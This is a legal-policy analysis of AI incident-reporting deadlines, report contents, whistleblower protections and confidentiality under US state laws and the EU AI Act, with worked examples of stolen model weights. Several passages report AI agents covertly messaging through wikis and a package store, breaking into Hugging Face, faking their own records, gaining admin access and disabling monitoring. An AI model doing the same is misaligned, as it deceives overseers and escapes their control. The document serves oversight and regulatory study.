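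According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois and New York also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent danger.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a limit for each type of harm:

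- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration or self-exfiltration of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

All four periods start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances, which it does not define. The five-day limit very likely covers theft by people, because the glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of the weights by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor". An intruder opening the files without copying them may therefore count too.

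For a company that has not signed the Code, the only deadline is "without undue delay". The Commission would probably treat the Code's periods as a guide to what that phrase means, but nobody has ruled on this. Companies that provide finished high-risk AI systems have separate deadlines under Article 73, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives as two, 10 or 15 days after they become aware of the incident.

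### Discovering, determining and becoming aware

Suppose a monitoring system shows that an unknown account has copied several terabytes from a storage server. An engineer who reads the alert has discovered something, but perhaps only a badly configured backup job. The company becomes aware of a theft only when it connects the alert with an intruder and with the model's weights. It determines that a critical safety incident has occurred only when somebody with authority compares the facts with the statute and reaches a conclusion. A reasonable belief doesn't require that decision, because it depends on the facts the company has, regardless of what its managers have concluded from them.

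EU rules on personal data breaches also use the phrase "becoming aware". European data protection authorities treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened, and they allow a short investigation before that point. The AI Office has not said whether it will read the Code in the same way, but this would be a natural model.

SB 53 does not define "discovering". A developer may discover an incident when it learns the facts that make the event reportable, or only when it realises that those facts amount to a critical safety incident. Route Fifty took the second view, describing California's law as requiring a report only when an incident had definitely taken place. The statute also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. Federal medical privacy rules address both points by treating a breach as discovered on the first day that any employee knew of it, or would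 have known with reasonable diligence. SB 53 has no such clause, so a developer could argue that it discovered nothing until an engineer's alert reached its lawyers.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft template for high-risk AI systems, has separate boxes for the date the incident was detected and the date the company realised it was reportable. With both dates, an authority can see how long the company took to decide.

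### How an investigation can lengthen the period

The effect of these words is largest when facts arrive slowly. Imagine the following sequence at a developer in San Francisco:

- Day 0: an alert shows unusual copying.
- Day 6: engineers confirm that an intruder took a frontier model's weights.
- Day 20: police report that somebody has been injured, and that the attacker probably used the stolen model.
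- Day 50: a forensic examination confirms it.
- Day 64: the company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident.

Under the Code, the company must report by day 11, and possibly sooner if the alert already made a theft of weights likely. In Illinois, the police report probably gives the company a reasonable belief, so the deadline is day 23. New York's deadline is also day 23 if the earlier starting event applies, but day 67 if the company may wait for its lawyers' conclusion. In California, the deadline could be day 35, 65 or 79, depending on whether the company "discovers" the incident when the police call, when the examiners confirm the link, or when the lawyers reach their conclusion.

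California's deadline can vary by as much as 44 days depending on which event starts the reporting period. That is more than the 12-day difference between a 15-day period and a 72-hour one.

A company that wanted more time could therefore ask an outside law firm whether the event qualifies and take no position until the firm answered. It could also choose not to look for victims, since none of the state triggers requires a developer to investigate. A reasonable-belief test makes the first tactic much less useful, because a court can work out from old emails what the staff knew and when. It does little to prevent the second, because a company that doesn't investigate won't learn the facts that would start the deadline.

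There is a good argument that California's 15 days should start before a developer finishes investigating. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, which somebody can write in an afternoon. The legislature must have meant most of the 15 days for finding out what happened, so a company that has already investigated for six weeks should not get another 15 days.

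Large developers must also describe in their published safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so deliberate delay could breach the framework as well as the deadline. Still, most investigations are honest. Early evidence about a break-in is often wrong, and a company that reported every unusual data transfer would mostly report routine activity such as backups.

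### A theft and an injury discovered on the same morning

At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, a security firm calls a large frontier developer that has signed the Code. The firm has proof that an attacker stole the weights of a model the developer released in 2026, then used the copy to disable the brakes on a warehouse crane, which broke a worker's arm. The developer checks its logs and immediately agrees, so discovery, determination, awareness and reasonable belief all happen at the same moment.

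| Latest time | Report | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | Police or another appropriate authority | 24 hours in all three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services; the Illinois agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| Saturday 6 March | AI Office, initial report on the theft | Five days under the Code |
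| Tuesday 16 March | Cal OES | 15 days |
| Tuesday 16 March | AI Office, initial report on the injury, if not already included | 15 days under the Code |

The emergency notice depends on what the attacker might do next. If the police have already arrested him and recovered the only copy, the earlier broken arm poses no imminent risk. If he is still free and has threatened another warehouse, the developer has until Tuesday morning to send the notice.

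The European report would be due earlier or later if some of the facts were different. If the crane stood in a major port and the attack damaged the port's control system beyond repair, the developer would have to report to the AI Office by Wednesday 3 March. If the worker had died and the attacker had used the model without stealing its weights, the developer would have until 11 March. General rules on counting time may also move a weekend deadline to the next working day, but the developer would be unwise to rely on them.

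Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a software vendor's summary, dates the Illinois reporting duty in the example from 1 January 2027. That fits the act's text better than the date from Davis Wright Tremaine, which lists incident reporting among the duties "beginning January 1, 2028" and would leave Illinois out of this calendar. In the EU, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that had not signed the Code could therefore argue in March that it did not yet have to report an incident involving an older model.

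### The same theft with an injury six months later

Now suppose the developer discovers the theft on 1 March, but the attacker does not use the copy until the autumn. The crane accident happens on Wednesday 1 September, and the developer learns of the accident and its link to the model at 09:00 that day.

The developer must still send the European AI Office an initial report on the theft by 6 March. The American deadlines all move to September, because there is no critical safety incident to discover until then. The developer would have to report to New York and Illinois by 09:00 on Saturday 4 September, at the start of the Labor Day weekend, and to Cal OES by Thursday 16 September.

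The New York report would then be due 187 days after the developer discovered the theft, and the California report 199 days after. Following half a year in which the developer could lawfully stay silent, New York's shorter deadline, which its legislators fought for, would bring the report forward by 12 days.

The injury also starts a new period under the Code. The developer has to report the serious harm to the worker's health by 16 September, even though it reported the theft in March. If it had been sending the AI Office routine updates since its first report on Friday 5 March, the next would be due on 17 September, a day too late to report the injury.

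### Follow-up reports

After the initial report, the Code requires the signatory to send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, adding whatever it has learned. In the March example, a developer that filed on 5 March would have to send its first update by 2 April. The signatory must also send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the incident being resolved. If the company resolved the crane incident on 30 April, the final report would be due by 29 June.

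Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. A company can therefore close a theft case while the thief still has the model. A rule that required recovery might keep companies reporting indefinitely, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file. But closing a case ends the reports due every four weeks, so companies have some reason to close cases early, and the AI Office will have to decide whether the measures were good enough.

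The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal says one would expect the template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

California doesn't require follow-up reports. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", and New York copied the sentence. Suppose a developer reports one broken arm to Cal OES and later learns that the same attacker injured 11 other people. It might have to file a new report if each attack is a separate incident. If the attacks are all part of the incident it already reported, it doesn't have to file anything, and the state's record will show one injury unless the developer chooses to amend its report. New York's office could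 use its rulemaking power to require updates.

### Deadlines in cybersecurity and securities law

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. In their Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) list this among the general duties that can apply to AI companies, and note that no federal law requires developers to report dangerous model behaviour as such. A determination is the most flexible starting event, but companies must make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. They must also amend the filing when missing information becomes available. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain neither requirement.

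The SEC's rule does not require an injury either. If a listed developer determined on 1 March that the theft of its weights was material, it would have to tell investors by Friday 5 March but would not yet have to report to Cal OES. However, a very large company might reasonably decide that one stolen model was not material, and the rule does not cover private companies.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is closer to the New York model. It will require companies in critical sectors to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and to send updates as they learn more. The requirement does not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. It is unclear whether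 CISA met that target. Reuters' September explainer does not mention CIRCIA among the duties already in force, which is weak evidence that it did not. The proposed rule counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, so a theft of weights would probably qualify even if nobody was harmed, provided the developer belonged to a covered sector.

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, and New York's office has the same power. CIRCIA looks strict enough on timing, but the federal rule must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk from AI models. CIRCIA is a general cybersecurity law, so it probably doesn't qualify.

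Under the EU's NIS2 directive, which member states apply through national laws, a covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident can be significant even if it is only "capable of causing" severe disruption, as the European Commission notes in its draft guidance on Article 73. The directive covers cloud providers, data centres and search engines but does not list AI developers as such, so it applies more clearly to Google than to Anthropic. Where it applies, a theft of weights could require a warning four days before the Code's deadline.

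### Early, thin reports or late, full ones

The police and other developers gain most from an early report, such as when they hear of a theft before it hurts anyone. Early reporting also matters because evidence disappears. The European Commission's draft guidance requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities before making changes that could hinder an inquiry, such as modifying log files. That safeguard works only if the authorities hear about the incident while the logs still exist.

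Early reports will often be wrong. In the first three days a company may not know who broke in, what they took or whether its model contributed to an injury. The engineers who can answer those questions are also trying to shut the intruder out. A mistaken report might send investigators after the wrong cause, but there are so few frontier developers that an official could call the company to check.

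A later report is more accurate, but it gives the company longer to choose its wording and leaves other developers exposed in the meantime. The Commission's dealings with OpenAI over Hugging Face suggest that officials need both early and later reports. OpenAI gave notice within about a day of when it says it discovered the incident, yet the AI Office was still asking basic questions in November.

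A staged system handles this better than a single deadline, provided that companies may leave gaps at first and must fill them later. The Code meets both conditions by requiring signatories to record in each report what they do not yet know, and to keep reporting until they do. New York will get a quick report but may never get a complete one. California's single 15-day deadline is too late for a warning about an attack in progress and probably too soon for a full explanation, since the Code allows 60 days after resolution for the root cause. California's 24-hour notice partly makes up for this, but only when lives are in immediate danger.

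## How incidents are found and what a report contains

Every reporting deadline starts from what the developer knows, so a developer that never looks for thefts or runaway agents may never have to report one. None of the three state laws directly requires developers to look. The EU rules come closer to requiring it, and they also require a much fuller report once a developer finds an incident.

### Whether a developer has to look

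California and New York do not require developers to log what their agents do or monitor the servers that hold their weights. The closest they come to a detection duty is requiring large developers to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" (the New York State Senate's wording) in their published safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster notes that the two states require identical frameworks.

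Each company chooses its own methods, but it then has to follow them and must not make materially false statements about whether it does. A developer that promises to review every alert from its weight servers within a day is therefore legally required to do so. If it promises only to investigate credible complaints, its duty starts when somebody else makes one. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have this duty.

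The topic is also narrower than it sounds. Most types of critical safety incident require an injury, so a company could cover the topic with a plan for learning about injuries and say little about how it would notice a theft. The company must separately describe how it secures unreleased weights, but that requirement is more about preventing theft than detecting it.

Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them. This arguably includes a duty to look for incidents, since a provider can hardly keep track of those it makes no effort to notice. The article also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, and it would be hard to call security adequate if the provider could not tell that someone had copied the weights.

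The European Commission's Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, and for companies that build on their models, to report incidents to them or to the AI Office. They must keep what they gather for at least five years, whereas the reporting sections of the California and New York laws set no period for keeping incident records.

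In their own monitoring, signatories only have to "consider" the methods the Code suggests for tracking models already on the market. The commitment covers a model's whole life, including testing, but a company that used only those methods would mostly monitor its customers and the press, whereas most of the 2026 incidents started in tests on the developers' own computers.

Watching the press would still have helped. Hugging Face noticed July's intrusion before OpenAI did, and independent researchers found the agents' traces on the German wiki. According to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*, OpenAI did not acknowledge that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards until Reuters published the story.

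The evidence in the Hugging Face case was also on OpenAI's own systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents set up their main message board on 8 July inside Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it by 13 July, a week before the date OpenAI gives for its discovery. Whether OpenAI broke any Californian rule by not noticing depends on what its framework promised.

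Companies find such behaviour when somebody looks for it. In May 2026 METR published a review of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No law required the companies to take part, but they supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done.

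### What California and New York ask for

Cal OES receives reports through a secure online portal. The agency's page about it, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites both developers and members of the public to use it. It takes reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use. According to the copy of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, an incident report must include four things:

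- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

New York's list is the same. Suppose the developer in the earlier example reports the warehouse attack, in which a thief used a stolen model to disable a crane and broke a worker's arm. The developer could give the date as 1 September and the reason as unauthorized exfiltration of weights resulting in bodily injury. The description might read, "An outside party used a copy of one of our models to disable a crane, injuring one worker." The developer would answer "no" to the question about internal use.

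That report arguably meets the statute, but it doesn't name the model or explain how the thief got in. Cal OES could not tell whether the thief still had the weights, had passed them on or was still running the model. The agency might not even learn that the theft happened in March, because when a theft injures someone months later, the act doesn't specify whether the "date" to report is that of the theft or the injury.

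The four items also leave out the date the developer discovered the incident. Since the 15-day deadline runs from discovery, Cal OES can't tell from the report whether it arrived on time.

Cal OES can probably add questions to its form, because the statute lists what the reporting mechanism must include but doesn't say it can include nothing else. A developer could argue that it has to answer only the original four questions. New York's office is in a stronger position, since it can write rules requiring more information after an incident.

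A short form suits a first report because a developer in the middle of an attack can complete it quickly, while a longer one might delay the warning. This reason is weaker if no other report follows, and neither state requires a second.

### The European template

The fields in the Commission's November 2025 template for general-purpose models follow the information that the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Under the Code, the first report must cover seven points to the best of the company's knowledge:

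- the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the material available that shows the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The final report adds a root cause analysis and any patterns connected with the incident that the company found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn about near misses from incident reports, but only those connected with a serious incident.

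A model's name is more useful to the AI Office than it would be to Cal OES. By the time a signatory releases a model, it must give the AI Office a detailed report on the model's abilities, risks and security. If the model is stolen, officials can look up how dangerous it is and how the company was protecting it. There may be no such report yet for an unreleased model.

Neither list includes the number of copies of the weights. The company usually can't know how many copies a thief has made, but it should know how many it had itself and on which servers or cloud services. That information would help investigators work out where the thief got in and whether other copies were exposed. The chain of events may reveal some of it, but a company could describe one break-in accurately without mentioning the other places where it stored the weights.

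The root cause analysis requirement was designed for incidents caused by a model's behavior. The company has to describe the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. This works when an agent has broken into another company's network. But when a human intruder steals the weights using an employee's password, no model outputs led to the theft, and the company has to explain it as best it can under the other headings.

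| What an authority might ask | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was involved? | Not required | Required in the first report |
| Is the model still running? | Only if the description mentions it | Probably clear from the end date and the company's response |
| How many copies of the weights exist? | Not required | Not required; the chain of events may help |
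| When did the developer find out? | Not required | Not on the Code's list |
| Why did it happen? | Only if the description mentions it | Required in the final report |
| What has the developer done about it? | Not required | Required in the first report |

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems covers the discovery of incidents better than the Code's list does, because it has separate boxes for detection and awareness. If the form for general-purpose models keeps strictly to the Code's list, it will have neither box, and the AI Office will have to ask for that information.

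A more detailed form may not lead to a more detailed report, because the Code lets the level of detail vary with the severity of the incident, which the company assesses first. When OpenAI's report on the German wiki came up in September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that an incident report could not be a mere formality and had to describe precisely the measures the company planned, according to Bénin Web TV.

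### Reports from the public

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, and New York and Illinois will also accept reports from the public. Public reports could help most with injuries the developer can't see, since a warehouse owner would know a crane had failed long before the developer did. A cloud company that notices a customer's weights leaving its data centre could file a report too, though it has no duty to.

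Members of the public will struggle to give the reasons an incident qualifies, as the form requires, because a victim rarely knows which model an attacker used or how much computing went into training it. Even Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents had attacked it. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, and New York's new office has the same discretion over public reports. This spares a small staff from having to review large numbers of complaints about chatbots, but it also lets them set aside a victim's report.

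### Disclosures by employees

Employees can often see what the developer has decided not to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection for them in California. Any employee may tell the authorities about a breach of the law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident, if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" may also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even when nobody has broken the law.

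The second level matters when a theft has not hurt anyone. Suppose a security engineer learns that an intruder has copied a model able to help make biological weapons. The company has no legal duty to report the theft, but the engineer could report it to the Attorney General and be protected from retaliation if the danger is grave enough. A marketing colleague who overheard the news would be protected only if the company had broken a law, for example by ignoring the security measures in its own framework.

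It isn't clear how many people are in the second group. LawAI thinks the definition could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Someone deciding whether to speak out has to guess how a court would read the definition and judge whether the danger is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk, which is difficult when the risk is new. LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage people from coming forward.

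The protection against retaliation covers only employees. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and outside firms to evaluate them, and these people may be the first to see a model escape. If a developer ends an evaluator's contract after a disclosure, the act gives the evaluator no claim. The state can fine a developer only up to $10,000 per violation for retaliating against an employee, though the employee can also sue for damages.

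Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for these disclosures. They must update the employee every month and their board every three months. A complaint made this way leaves a dated record inside the company, which could later show when the developer first knew of an incident, but it doesn't notify the state.

MultiState notes that New York left whistleblower provisions out of the final RAISE Act. The omission matters less because, according to LawAI, the state's general whistleblower law is already broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects reports of serious danger to a single person. Illinois, by contrast, strengthened the requirements for internal reporting channels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

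In Europe, the Code encourages signatories not to retaliate against "any person" who tells the authorities about systemic risks they learned of while working for the company, which is broad enough to include contractors. However, this is only one of the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture, so a company could probably comply without it. The AI Act extends the binding protections of the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act.

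### Summaries of risk from internal use

Even when no incident has occurred, the state laws require large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, for example to write code or run experiments. In California the summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. New York's office has to agree to any other schedule. Illinois also requires periodic summaries, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

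These summaries could show an authority that a danger is growing before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's disclosure in early October that its internal agents could switch off monitoring is a good test of whether they do. The company's framework has to cover the risk of models circumventing oversight, so any later assessment should cover the problem. If OpenAI reports every three months, Cal OES should know about it by early January, even if the company decided that it was not a critical safety incident.

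How much Cal OES learns depends on what the company chooses to write. Neither California nor New York lists what a summary must contain, and one sentence about "weaknesses in monitoring, since corrected" might be enough. The laws also don't define internal use. If the term excludes testing, the summaries won't cover the setting where most of the 2026 escapes began.

The EU's equivalent is the report on each model. Signatories must generally send the AI Office a new version at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, unless the model hasn't changed. They must also update it when a serious incident or near miss seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The report must cover how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or test other models. But the AI Office normally receives it only when the model goes on the market, so it may know little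 about models a company is still testing.

### Who checks the developer's judgment

Developers decide for themselves whether to report an incident, and officials don't see the reasoning when a company decides not to. Outside auditors could check such decisions, but Mission Local notes that SB 53 left out the audits that SB 1047 would have required. Illinois will require independent auditors to assess every year whether large developers have complied with its law, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The auditors could ask to see the incidents a company chose not to report, but the first audits are more than a year away, and nobody yet knows how thorough they will be.

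For now, outsiders can investigate only if the developer invites them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, who worked on its premises for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, most of which were missing a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use.

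This access let them check how complete and reliable their evidence was. When they asked for more data, OpenAI supplied it, and they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them. They estimated from this sample that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also found that agents had faked parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case they found was a small trial. An official applying California's deception category would need this kind of fact, but a four-item report need not include it.

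OpenAI limited the inquiry to 18 days in June and July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about which models were involved and how the agents had behaved. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the security breach had gone, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data from the company. They also could not test the main model involved because it was not available to them.

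OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, though it stands by its findings. METR also acknowledges that its editing decisions were affected by its awareness that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation, and so would not have had to consider this.

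A government inspector would have faced some of the same limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators needed AI agents to do much of the reading, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, its own agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, which OpenAI copied for the investigators a day later. METR thought it unlikely that OpenAI's agents had altered the messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

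## Who may see the reports

A California incident report goes to Cal OES, which must review it but need not show it to anyone else. Neither the public nor a company that the model attacked can get a copy by asking for one. New York will also keep its reports from the public. The European Commission has confirmed receiving some reports but has published none.

### Where a California report can go

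Cal OES hosts the reporting portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where it promises that anyone can file "confidentially". The centre coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks, and by law its members include the state Attorney General's office, the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security. Neither the page nor SB 53 explains whether those members can read reports about AI. The act lets only staff with a specific need to know see reports "related to internal use" of a model, but sets no such limit for other incident reports.

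California's Public Records Act lets anyone request a state agency's documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and disclosures by employees. Under AGORA's copy of the act, Cal OES or the Attorney General "may transmit" an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but may still send the report after doing so.

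The act allows the reports to be sent to legislators and the Governor but doesn't require it, although CalMatters, a non-profit news site, wrote that both will receive them. The act doesn't even require Cal OES to send reports to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue a developer for filing late. Illinois avoids that problem by requiring developers to report directly to its Attorney General.

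The list of recipients leaves out local police, other states, foreign governments and other AI developers. If thieves used a flaw in widely sold storage software to copy one company's weights, Cal OES could send the report to the FBI but has no express permission to send it to a rival that runs the same software. Cal OES could probably issue a general warning, since nothing in the act forbids that. Ziosi expects many governments to want reports of serious harm that models cause within their borders. California could reach those governments most easily through the federal government.

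Reports held by other agencies may be less protected than those held by the Office of Emergency Services. The exemption covers reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", so it doesn't cover a 24-hour emergency notice to a police department, although the records law separately protects investigators' files. The federal Freedom of Information Act applies to any copy held by a federal agency. Its exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of a report, but not necessarily all of it.

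An exemption from the Public Records Act generally allows an agency to refuse a request for records but doesn't forbid it to publish them. Cal OES could therefore argue that it may itself release the facts of an incident, subject to trade-secret law and its promise of confidentiality. Developers may publish their own reports.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill originally required public disclosure of assessments of risk from models in internal use. The September 2025 amendments required confidential summaries for Cal OES instead.

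### The annual summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the Legislature and the Governor, and the public should be able to download it under the state's usual rules for such documents. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar summary of employees' disclosures, which must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

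Anonymity is hard to achieve with so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, xAI and OpenAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. Several more almost certainly qualify now, but the total is still small. Suppose the first summary describes one incident in which agents used inside a company suppressed monitoring alerts. Most informed readers would think of OpenAI, which disclosed in October that its agents could do this. To prevent that guess, Cal OES would have to cut the description to something like "one incident involving deception".

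Statistical agencies usually withhold small numbers. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, does not publish patient counts from 1 to 10. If Cal OES followed that rule, its summary might go years without any figures.

Developers could also learn more from the summary than the public could. If it counted two incidents and Anthropic had filed one report, Anthropic would know that another company had filed the other. A hospital using a product built on one of the models involved would learn nothing it could act on, because, as CalMatters points out, the public won't know which models they were.

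The summary for 2026 may be nearly empty. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Cal OES decided the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. The other known breaches probably fell below it too. The most likely entry is OpenAI's disclosure about monitoring, if the company filed a report on it. Cal OES could truthfully report no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though four developers admitted that year that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

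Readers could not tell whether a zero in the summary meant that nothing had happened, that every incident fell below the threshold, or that developers had failed to report. The number could also be low because the summary counts only incidents that Cal OES has already reviewed. Cal OES could make the count more useful by adding how many reports it received from the public and how many it judged to fall outside the definition, and the act doesn't seem to prevent this.

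### New York's rules

New York's reports are also exempt from public disclosure, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services may share them with "other governmental entities at its discretion", according to Morrison Foerster. This is broader than California's list and might include a city police force or another state. The office must produce annual reports from 1 January 2028, a year after the reporting duty begins, with the same kind of anonymous totals as California's. New York will also publish the names of the large developers that file disclosure statements, so anyone trying to identify a company will have a short official list to start from.

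Morrison Foerster notes that the office may impose additional "reporting or publication requirements" to further safety and transparency. It could perhaps require a developer to publish an account of an incident once the danger had passed. The office has not yet proposed such a rule, and a developer would probably object that it defeats the exemption the legislature gave developers' reports.

### What the Commission may publish

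Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections, security interests and legal proceedings. Article 55 extends this protection to information from providers of models with systemic risk. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings under Article 78. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that protects it, so it has clearer authority to share reports with foreign regulators than Cal OES does.

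Anyone living in the EU can request an incident report from the Commission under the EU's access-to-documents regulation, because EU law does not exempt these reports as a class. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing the report. A journalist who requested OpenAI's report would probably be refused while the AI Office was still asking questions, but could appeal to the EU's courts. California's statute does exempt incident reports from public requests, so the same journalist would have little basis for challenging a refusal there.

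In practice the Commission has told reporters little. It said that it had a report from OpenAI, for example, but not when the report arrived. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Commission also did not publicly identify the companies that received its 29 August requests for information on safety and security. Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in October, according to Bot Mutiny. The AI Act does not appear to require an annual summary of incidents involving general-purpose models, so outsiders depend on what the Commission tells reporters.

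### Whether victims have a right to be told

None of the four regimes appears to give the victim of an incident a right to be told about it. SB 53's emergency notice goes to an authority, and its list of permitted recipients includes no companies or private individuals. The EU's Code of Practice requires the first report to identify who was harmed, so the AI Office may learn of the harm before the victim does, but the Code doesn't require the office or the developer to tell the victim.

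KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. A smaller firm with weaker monitoring might have found out only if OpenAI chose to tell it. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations, but no AI law set a deadline for doing so.

Data-breach laws give victims much more information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must tell people without undue delay when a breach of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk. California requires businesses to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information an intruder has taken, and since January 2026 they have had to do so within 30 days of discovering the breach. If more than 500 residents are affected, the business must also send a copy of the notice to the Attorney General, who posts it online with the company's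 name. If a developer's stolen model injures someone, the incident is instead counted in an anonymous total.

Data-breach laws would not have helped Hugging Face much, because they put the duty on the organisation that held the data. If an AI agent copies customer records from a retailer, the retailer must tell its customers once it discovers the theft. The agent's developer may know first, from its own logs, but breach laws don't normally require the developer to tell the retailer. These laws also don't cover model weights, which are not personal information.

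Older legal principles may fill part of the gap. American courts sometimes hold that a person who has created a danger of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent it, which can mean warning those at risk. SB 53 preserves existing legal rights and remedies, so it leaves that duty in place. Because the duty concerns physical harm, it would help a factory whose machinery an AI agent had tampered with more than a company that had lost files.

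European victims also have limited ways to complain. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, which include incident reporting. A separate channel does, but only from companies that build AI systems on the provider's model. Hugging Face could use that channel against OpenAI only if it built on an OpenAI model. Other victims can still write to the Commission, but not as formal complainants.

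### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any new limit on access to public records. The Legislature justified the limit in SB 53 by saying that reports may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, and a detailed account published before anyone had repaired the flaw would have helped other attackers. After a theft of weights, the thief might also learn from publicity that the police were looking, or potential buyers might learn that a stolen model was available.

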